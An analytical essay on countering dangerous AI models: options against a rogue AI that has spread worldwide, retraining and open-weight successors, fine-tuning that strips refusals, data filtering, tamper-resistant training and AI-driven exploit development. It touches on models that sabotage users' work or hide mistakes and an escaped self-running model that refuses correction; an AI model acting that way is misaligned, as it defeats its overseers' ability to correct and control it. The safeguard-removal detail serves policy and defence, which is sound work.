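*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) examines what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, against a hostile AI that had spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened human well-being or the survival of the US government. It therefore leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI.

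Vermeer considers an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and two forms of specialised AI. The table also includes a judgement about stored files, which he discusses only briefly.

| Response | What it would do | Running copies | Stored files | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space would damage electronics and power grids below | Stop where the machines or their power supply fail | Probably survive on shielded or disconnected drives | Loss of power and communications for huge numbers of people; possible nuclear war |
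| Internet shutdown | Keeps copies from spreading and coordinating | Carry on where they are | Unaffected | Disruption of finance, public safety, industry and the armed forces |
| "Digital vermin" | Self-spreading programs use up the computing the AI needs | Slow down or stop | Unaffected | Owners lose the use of their machines too, and the programs may be hard to remove |
| Hunter/killer AI | Finds the hostile AI on infected machines and removes it | Stop where the hunter wins | Disappear only from machines the hunter can reach | People may lose control of the hunter as well |

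The electromagnetic pulse is the most violent option. Near its maximum strength, it would induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy many small components. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres often have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions.

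It is hard to think of a case in which an electromagnetic pulse would be the right choice. The pulse is likely to damage the power grid, with its long lines, more than well-shielded servers. It might therefore do more harm to the people fighting the AI than to the AI, which could restart from backups or keep running on protected machines. It would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. If the government already knows which data centres matter, cutting off their electricity is a far less destructive way to stop them.

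Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has no central switch. One approach would be for the largest network companies to stop telling other networks where to send traffic. The US government would need nearly all of these companies to act together, and most of them are probably outside the United States.

Another option would target the directory system that turns website names into numerical addresses. This would be politically easier, because twelve organisations run its central servers, nine based in the United States and the others in allied countries. However, many networks keep temporary copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist, as Vermeer observes, for the convenience of people.

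Governments could also physically disconnect cables and the exchanges where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks, and a capable AI might find a way through whatever stayed connected.

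Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to remove them machine by machine without the internet to coordinate the work. Containment could still be valuable at the very beginning, when few machines have a copy, but that moment might well have passed by the time governments agreed that the danger justified cutting off everybody's internet.

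If it worked as planned, specialised AI would do less damage to everyone else. Digital vermin would have to spread and adapt faster than the hostile AI could remove them. Their designers could include an off switch for use after the crisis, but the hostile AI might find it and use it first. Hunter/killer AI would be harder to control. Tight restrictions may cause it to lose to an unrestricted opponent, but without them people may end up with two AIs they can't stop. Its main advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the hostile AI would have to break into machines and defend them. Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other options, but stresses that it is highly speculative.

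A copy on an unplugged drive matters less when a model is running itself than when a state holds the copy. A government's technicians can plug the drive in whenever they want, but a model with no running copies can't do that unless it has left some automatic process to restart it, controls robots, or has human helpers. Stopping every running copy of a self-running model at once might therefore be enough, although missing a single one could make the effort fail. If the model's weights are public, someone could also restart it by accident or on purpose. Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which makes his case harder than one involving today's agents.

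He suggests that governments could combine the options, starting with specialised AI, then restricting the internet, and using the pulse only as a last resort. But hunters that spread over the network would also find it harder to reach their targets once the network was down. He concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. He recommends prevention above all, and planning with other countries beforehand so that they could act together, quickly and locally.

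His verdict is well supported for the options he examined. But he deliberately left out local responses and assumed there was no time to build a coalition, so the study doesn't show that coordinated action would fail. If many governments could quickly find and switch off suspect data centres in their own countries, they would have a better chance than any one government trying to disable the world's electronics or internet.

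### Finding out who is attacking

Governments can cooperate in this way only if they know what they are dealing with. RAND ran an exercise on this problem four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots and essential infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, officials learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

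Participants' preferred response depended largely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the spread. A government that mobilised against China first would find it very hard to ask for that help a week later. Participants in every run therefore wanted the government to become much faster at working out who is behind an AI-enabled attack.

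Attackers are harder to identify when a model's weights have been stolen or published. Investigators might capture one of the attacking agents and establish which model it uses, but a spy agency, a criminal gang and a runaway agent could all be using the same one. To tell them apart, investigators would need other evidence, such as who paid for the computing or whether somebody was sending the agents instructions. An attacking state would also have an incentive to claim that its model had escaped.

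The exercise cannot show how long attribution would take, because the organisers gave participants the answer at the start of the second round. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places, so the results are better evidence of what experts think officials would need than of what a real cabinet would do. The conflict between the responses still seems real, since it follows from the choices themselves and not from who took part.

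Participants also chose measures that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing ways to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues report that participants thought the government had little ability to shut down systems selectively, and would need arrangements with the companies that make and operate them, including foreign ones. Of these measures, isolating a data centre most directly affects a running copy. It cuts the agents there off from other machines but keeps their files and records for investigators, whereas wiping the machines would destroy that evidence.

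## Retraining the next model, and whom the correction reaches

A developer that finds a fault in a released model can train a successor without it, either by continuing to train the old weights or by starting from scratch. The successor is a new file, so the correction reaches only holders who download it and switch. Every older copy keeps working as before.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 covered every user, but with an open-weight model each holder decides whether to switch. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an August 2025 review of methods by the UK AI Security Institute, therefore sets a modest goal for replacing a harmful model: to slow the spread of copies by closing the download page, and to make the old model obsolete sooner by releasing a safer successor.

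### If 99% of holders switch

Suppose a million people and companies hold copies of a model, and 1,000 of them use it for crime. Researchers discover that the model is dangerously good at helping with hacking. The developer publishes a successor that refuses to help with hacking and is slightly better at everything else, and 99% of holders switch. The other 10,000 keep using the old version.

The table shows two ways this could happen.

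| | Before the successor | Criminals switch as often as everyone else | No criminal switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders still using the old version | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Criminals among them | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Criminals as a share of those holders | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |

The developer could truthfully announce a 99% switching rate if criminal use of the old version had almost ended, but also if only harmless users had switched and every criminal still had the old version. The second case is closer to what one should expect, because the correction removes what the criminals wanted.

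Some criminals would switch anyway. A careless one may use whatever version a program downloads automatically, and another may accept losing the help with hacking because the successor writes much more convincing emails. If hosting sites have taken down the old version, people who turn to crime later will find the corrected one first, and some won't look further. None of this has much effect on a skilled group that already has the old file and knows why it wants to keep it.

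### How long old versions stay in use

Good figures on how long people keep using old open-weight models are scarce. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. A good new model can therefore spread quickly.

But download figures measure new copies rather than copies in use, so a company that has run the same file since 2023 adds nothing to the 2025 figures. Companies that serve open models to customers could provide much better evidence by publishing how their traffic divides between old and new versions, although this would miss people who run a model privately.

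Ordinary holders often have good reasons to keep an old version. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed in wide use even though newer ones were available. Holders may have tested the old version thoroughly, or trained it further on their own documents, and would have to repeat that work with the successor. Some of the ten popular models were about 400 times the size of others, and people who picked a small model because it fits on their computer can't replace it with a large one. So a developer that has published several sizes would need to correct each of them.

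### Faulty aims and hostile holders

Switching rates mean something different when the fault lies in the model's own aims. If a model occasionally sabotages its user's work or hides its mistakes, the holder is a likely victim and will usually want the correction.

If each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious failure in a year, a million copies would produce about ten failures a year, and the 10,000 copies left after the switch to the successor would produce one every ten years on average. That reduction practically solves the problem if a failure means a company loses some files. But if a single failure could do enormous damage, for instance because the model starts copying itself to other machines, an almost 10% chance of one each year is still far too high.

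The people who keep the faulty version in this case are mostly those who don't know about the fault. The model may be built into a product under another name, or they may have stopped following the developer's announcements. Warnings and searches for old copies can help these people, but do little about someone who keeps the old version on purpose. An escaped model that runs itself counts as a hostile holder, since it presumably would not replace its own weights with corrected ones.

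A holder who willingly adopts the correction can still lose it by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on common, harmless datasets weakened models' safety training. A bank that trains the corrected version on its own customer letters might weaken the correction without noticing, so it would need to retest the model afterwards.

The successor has to do more when the problem is misuse, because a person who wants to misuse it will try to remove the correction and can also use an older model. A safeguard in the successor therefore restricts only abilities that this person can't already get from other weights. For example, training the successor to refuse to explain a dangerous procedure achieves very little if an older model explains it just as well.

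### Stopping successors altogether

A government could instead stop developers from training or releasing more capable successors. This would limit how capable the models that people can download or steal become. That limit matters more as models grow, because removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite.

During a halt on successors, holders could still improve the models they have. They can fine-tune a model (train it further on material of their choice) or give it better tools, such as a web browser or software that divides a long task among several agents.

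Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI ran the most informative test of how far this can go. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated an attacker who had strong technical skills, good data and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores.

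The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, with no loss of general ability. They then trained it in biology, using a web browser and data from experts, and separately in hacking, using 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

The biology training raised scores substantially on many tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The trained model beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

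The hacking training raised the model's scores on the hardest competition challenges by less than the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. When it had a browser, it didn't use it in 74% of attempts.

Repeated attempts might have helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges if it could try each one 367 times. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine can make that many attempts, but so many failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

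Fine-tuning removed refusals completely and added a moderate amount of knowledge, but it couldn't turn a mediocre agent into a good one. That supports the case for halting successors, since general skill at long tasks seems to come mainly with the next model. But the result may not hold for other models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily as an agent, which left less to gain. The team also used fairly simple tools and little data, and anyone can write better software for the same weights years later.

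Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did a milder version of the test on Inkling, an open-weight model it released in 2026. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it trained variants to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what other open models gave. The company does not mention extra training in biology or hacking, so the test shows more about the effect of removing refusals than about what a well-funded attacker could add.

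Both companies justified their releases partly by comparison with models already available. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This is a fair way to judge one release, but if each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, developers can reach a very dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend also judging the absolute risk.

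A halt on successors would stop this drift, but a broad halt would also stop the corrected successors that users of older models need. A narrower order could allow retraining that repairs a fault and forbid training that makes a model more capable. Inspectors would find this distinction hard to enforce because developers usually do both in the same release.

### Whether other developers would catch up

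The usual objection is that a halt binds only the developers who comply, and that others will use the time to catch up. Evidence from the past two years supports this. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable safety tests. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading American models in July 2026. Zhang adds that commercial and geopolitical competition discourages any single developer from holding back.

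How much a halt by the leading developers achieves depends on whether the developers behind them rely on their work. Suppose open-weight developers are eight months behind the best closed models, and the closed developers stop training on January 1. Until September, the open-weight developers are catching up with models that existed before the halt, so the halt has little effect on what people can download. After that, developers who distill the leaders' models or copy their published methods would slow down, since there is nothing new to copy, while those who do their own research would carry on and take the lead.

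The halt would protect against theft much sooner, because a thief who broke in that summer would find nothing better than the January weights.

The objection is therefore strong against a long halt that covers only a few companies in one country. By the end of such a halt, the best weights could belong to a developer that does less safety testing and publishes everything. The objection is weaker against a short halt, or one combined with limits on the followers' computing, such as the Commerce Department's November rule. It shows that the months gained run out, but they could still be useful.

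Amodei wants a different policy. In a July 2026 statement, he wrote that Anthropic is not advocating a ban on open-weight models as a category. He asked for chip controls, an end to industrial-scale distillation, and safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. His critics accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its closed-model business from competition. The accusation is a reason to examine the details of any testing rule, but a rule that covered every capable model would at least bind less cautious developers as well as cautious ones.

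### Safeguards inside the next release

If developers release successors with open weights, they can try to build in safeguards that are hard for holders to remove. Researchers on the UK AI Security Institute's safeguards team gave their best guesses about how well the available methods work. The table summarises their written judgements on four of these methods.

| Method | What it can do | Main weakness |
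|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Leaves the model with little knowledge of a dangerous subject; can resist malicious retraining more than ten times as well as defences added later | Filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the data |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Suppresses harmful abilities the model already has | A few dozen training examples can undo it within minutes |
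| Separate filters shipped with the weights | Prevent accidents and stop unskilled misusers | Anyone can switch them off |
| Withdrawing and replacing the model | Slows the spread of copies and makes the old model obsolete sooner | Cannot undo the release |

The team considers data filtering one of the two most important methods. The other is an audit in which testers get the model's weights before release and try to make it as dangerous as they can, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The high rating for filtering deserves slight caution because it rests partly on a study that the institute's own staff helped run.

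#### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reasoned that someone with a copy of a model can easily restore knowledge that has only been suppressed, but has to teach the model anything it never learned. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on all the text, and others on versions without material on dangerous biology.

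The filter first searched each document for terms from a list, such as names associated with pathogens. It then passed any document with at least two of them to a small AI classifier, which checked whether the content was really a concern. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training did. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, more than 8% of the total. The models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

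The researchers then attacked the models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for all of its roughly 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as the best defences added after initial training could resist. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, so an ordinary company can adapt a filtered model to its own work without accidentally bringing back the dangerous knowledge.

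The attack took two H200 chips about 17 hours, which comes to roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone who can run it could easily run it for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, since the biology collection they used belongs to a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous instructions could take more expertise. But, as with removing refusals, only one group has to supply the money and expertise.

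Filtering fails more simply when the user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. An agent with a search engine could find such papers by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model adds little. That answer is fair for single facts but less convincing for a long procedure, where much of the help is in finding the right papers and explaining how they fit together.

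It is also unclear whether filtering works for large models. The study's models were small and weak, and the tests covered knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It had cut several biology datasets by about half, yet after both models received the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that cut. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains.

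The two results are compatible, because halving the material on a subject is very different from removing almost all of it. A model that reads 500 explanations of a method may learn it as well as one that reads 1,000. A convincing answer would require testing a strict filter on a model close to the frontier. Thinking Machines adds that a model with strong general reasoning might work out the missing knowledge for itself. The company thinks this is less likely for facts that scientists learned only by experiment, such as the exact conditions under which a procedure works.

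Filtering training data seems to be a poor way to correct a model's faulty aims. Two other research groups removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime doesn't depend on any particular facts. If they are right, a developer can use filtering against misuse but has to correct a model's aims by later training. That training is easier to undo than filtering, although this matters less when whoever holds the copy wants the correction to last.

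A developer also can't apply the filter to an existing model. A successor that starts from the old weights inherits whatever they contain, so filtering requires training a new model from scratch, at full cost.

#### Training that resists tampering

Tamper-resistant training starts from a finished model, so it takes much less compute than training a new one. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. After this training, dangerous text produces internal numbers unrelated to the ones it produced before, while harmless text produces nearly the same ones. The model then can't make much use of what it knows about the dangerous subject. A refinement disturbs the internal numbers during training and teaches the model to behave safely anyway.

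O'Brien and colleagues tested both methods on their unfiltered models. The methods did about as well as filtering against ordinary prompts, including deliberately misleading ones. They did much worse under further training, probably because the knowledge was still in the weights. Even training on the encyclopedia articles quickly made them ineffective. Tse and colleagues describe similar findings for methods meant to make a model forget a subject, which researchers have broken with as few as ten unrelated training examples. An attacker doesn't even have to collect harmful examples to retrain a model, because they can prompt the safe model to write them.

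Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering questions even when given the relevant summary, where filtering alone had failed. But when the researchers first retrained the models and then also supplied the summaries, every combination of defences failed. A serious attacker could easily do this, and would naturally try several methods at once.

Most released models have weaker protection than this. Developers usually just train them to refuse, and Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals are now available. Current tamper-resistant training can prevent some casual misuse, and it might make an attacker spend an afternoon instead of a few minutes. But it doesn't justify publishing weights that would be too dangerous without it.

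#### Weights that need permission to run

Filtering and tamper-resistant training are meant to make a copy permanently safe. A developer could instead publish weights that only run with its continuing permission, so that it could still halt copies on other people's machines. For example, it could encrypt the weights so that only a verified chip can unlock them, using keys from the developer's server that soon expire. The developer would halt the model by no longer renewing the keys. Tying the weights permanently to one chip would stop people from passing on a working copy, but the developer could not later withdraw permission from the original holder.

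Neither version has a track record with large language models. Tse and colleagues call encryption of this kind promising in concept but say nobody has demonstrated it at the scale of a leading model. The small tests described earlier provide very little evidence about how it would perform on a terabyte of weights that thousands of customers need to run at full speed.

The scheme also has a basic weakness that filtering doesn't, because it depends on keeping a secret. The chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and if one skilled attacker copies the decrypted weights out of one chip, everyone can run that copy without a key. A developer would have to secure every approved chip against its owner, including owners with laboratories and plenty of time.

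Even if the scheme worked, people who chose open weights to avoid an off-switch would object. A hospital with a poor internet connection could also lose its model whenever it couldn't renew a key. Those users would probably prefer an older model without the lock.

A developer could also leave the dangerous abilities out of the model it publishes. Tse and colleagues mention recent work that trains a model so that particular abilities sit in separate modules, which the developer can remove before release. A vetted laboratory could then use the complete model on the developer's servers, while everyone else downloads the version without those modules. Researchers have so far shown this only at small scale. Holders can't unlock modules they never received, though they could still try to teach the model the missing skills.

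#### Keeping the weights back for a while

Keeping the weights on the developer's machines is the only form of revocable access that already works. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service that lets customers train a model with their own data and methods while the company keeps the weights. Customers get much of the freedom that open weights offer, though the company concedes that fine-tuning allows more scope for misuse than prompting does.

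Developers can also use such access as a stage before full release. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to Tse and colleagues. It first let selected security partners examine the model, then offered wider access over the internet, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If the partners had found a serious fault, Z.ai could still have corrected it for everyone.

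## Building defences before the copies are misused

Retraining can keep a dangerous ability out of the next model, but people who hold the old weights will still have it. Others can still reduce the harm it does. A model that is very good at breaking into a particular program is much less useful to a criminal once nearly everyone has repaired that program, and they can do this without finding the criminal's copy of the model.

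*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, defined as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. It treats what the models can do and how many people have them as fixed, and looks for changes society can make around them. Some measures prevent a harmful use, some defend against it, and others repair the damage. For example, a hospital worried about hackers might update its software, and also keep backups so that it can go on treating patients after an attack.

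### The comparison defenders have to win

Dangerous abilities have usually appeared first in closed models, and open-weight models have matched them after a lag. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this lag an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that the best closed models show what criminals will soon be able to do, which gives everyone else limited time to prepare.

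Toner argues that training the best model gets more expensive every year, so few organisations can afford it and governments can keep track of them. But matching any fixed level of ability, such as the level needed to attack a power grid, gets cheaper. Often, within a couple of years, an ability that required a world-class cluster requires only a gaming chip. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch everyone who owns land. She therefore opposes trying to prevent the spread of misusable models indefinitely, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend, but she supports delays of months or years because they lengthen the buffer. Forecasting abilities also lengthens it.

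Whether the buffer is long enough depends on a comparison, with both sides counted from the day the ability first exists in any model:

- **Defenders' time:** getting access to a capable model, finding the weakness, writing a fix, and getting people to install it.
- **Attackers' time:** obtaining a capable copy, and using it to build a working attack.

Defence against a particular weakness succeeds if defenders fix it before attackers can exploit it. Suppose a closed model gains the ability to find such weaknesses on January 1 and an open-weight model matches it on June 1. A browser company that gets early access on February 1 might find a flaw by March 1, release a fix two weeks later, and have it on users' machines by March 22, ten weeks before the weights come out. A maker of hospital equipment could find a flaw on the same day but need three months to test new firmware. Some hospitals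 would then install it only at their yearly maintenance, leaving them exposed for months. A company without early access starts looking for flaws on June 1, the same day as the attackers.

Toner accepts that defenders could fail. New techniques could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded better at hacking, or several dangers could arrive within a couple of years. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would help with machines more capable than humans, because societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none of adapting to such machines.

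### Estimates of the lag in 2026

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model that scores about the same as a new open-weight one, then counting the time between their releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before the weights of Kimi K3 came out. Barry made a similar comparison for Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The most recent estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

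| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability of the best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against earlier leading scores | 93 days |

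AISI's short tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a website. Its long ones are closer to a real intrusion. One requires a model to complete 32 steps in a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the results from long tasks as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks and no defenders were watching them. But a criminal who wants to rob a company has to complete a whole attack, so the longer estimate may matter more. The gap has narrowed on both measures. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

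These figures could be wrong in either direction. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. But *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

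A single average also hides large differences between tasks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). There was no lag on that test. Building a working attack is harder. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected companies in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so the buffer for this task lasted less than five months.

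Four to seven months seems a reasonable planning figure for how long downloadable models will take to match the hacking abilities of closed ones. On December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so a downloadable model could do the same between January and April 2027 if the lag holds. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution about the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but told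 organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### Why a fix can arrive too late

AI has made finding flaws much faster. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Anthropic says that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. After Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits better models and the company's own methods of directing them and filtering out false alarms.

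Getting fixes onto people's machines has not sped up nearly as much. Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the program before and after the change, work out what the flaw was, and attack everyone who hasn't updated. Developing such an attack used to take scarce experts weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 such attacks took a month or more.

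A team at Anthropic gave several Claude models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked them to build attacks. One of them, Mythos Preview, built its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight in about 12 hours. The models had no source code for Windows, but Mythos Preview turned 8 of 21 Windows fixes into attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated one of those eight flaws unlikely to be exploited.

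| Software | How long a fix takes to reach users | How long a model needs to attack the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Median of 19 days between the visible change in the source code and the release | Under an hour for Mythos Preview's fastest exploit |
| Windows, on a fast managed update service | 7 days to reach 90% of devices, with a forced restart on day 11 | Mythos Preview would finish all eight attacks before any device had the update |
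| Typical business software | Many weeks or months | Not tested |

These tests leave out some of an attacker's work. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other protections, and the Windows attacks only help someone who already has access to the machine. An attacker also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Epoch AI's researchers ran a more realistic test with GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. They gave it a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since that version's release. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's summary, reports that the model built an attack for each of six consecutive releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours and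 could read any file on the victim's computer as soon as the victim opened a web page. The model rediscovered the same unpublished flaw each time to break out of the browser's protective sandbox. Mozilla fixed the flaw on October 27, after Epoch AI had reported it.

Mozilla had been using leading closed models to look for flaws in Firefox since at least February, but researchers still attacked the browser successfully with a downloadable model in the autumn. Early access had reduced the number of flaws without removing them all. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla says that defenders finally have a chance to win decisively. The Firefox result makes that look optimistic, at least for now. But the same researchers spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in the same way and failed. Strong defences can therefore hold out against a capable open model, although a better model may succeed.

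Software makers can shorten the period in which a fix is public but not installed. Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one. Epoch AI advises against publishing fixes together if an attacker could chain the flaws. Xiao and colleagues propose rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out whole classes of error. That would protect users against flaws nobody has found yet, but rewriting old software is slow. It also does little for the control systems and medical devices already in service, which are often the hardest to update.

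### When attackers steal the copy

All the lag estimates assume that attackers wait for somebody to publish a comparable model. A thief who takes the weights of the best closed model has its abilities at once, so the lag falls to zero. If the theft happens while the developer is still testing the model, the thief may have it before the companies that were due to get early access. The only remaining delay is the time needed to build an attack, which for some flaws is now a matter of hours.

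A thief who keeps the weights private would probably use them against a limited number of targets. Once the stolen material gets out, everyone else is in danger too. This happened when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files. Experts widely attribute the tool to the US National Security Agency.

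| Date | What happened | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers announce that they have stolen hacking tools | |
| March 14, 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw | 0 |
| April 14, 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| May 12, 2017 | WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locks files and demands a ransom, uses EternalBlue | 59 |
| June 27, 2017 | NotPetya, a more destructive program, uses it too | 105 |

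According to press reports, the NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, so Microsoft released a fix a month before EternalBlue became public. Yet WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. The health service's technology agency had told the trusts in March and again in April to install the patch. The patch protected every computer that had it from EternalBlue, but two months was too short for many owners to install it, and NotPetya still infected unprotected machines three and a half months after the patch's release.

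A stolen model would be harder to prepare for than EternalBlue, which used a particular flaw that its owner knew about, because a model can find flaws that nobody has listed. The developer could run its own copy on widely used software and report what it finds, hoping to find the same flaws as the thief. GLM-5.3 repeatedly used the same unpublished flaw in Firefox, which suggests that this would work at least some of the time. But the developer would first have to know about the theft, and it may get no warning if the thief never advertises the stolen model.

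WannaCry also shows how someone can halt copies without finding them. Before spreading, the program tried to contact a website with a long, meaningless name. If it got an answer, it stopped. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed on May 12 that nobody owned the name and registered it for about $10, without knowing what this would do. New copies then shut down wherever they could reach the site. He suspected that the program's makers had added the check to detect whether researchers were studying it in an artificial environment, where every address seems to answer.

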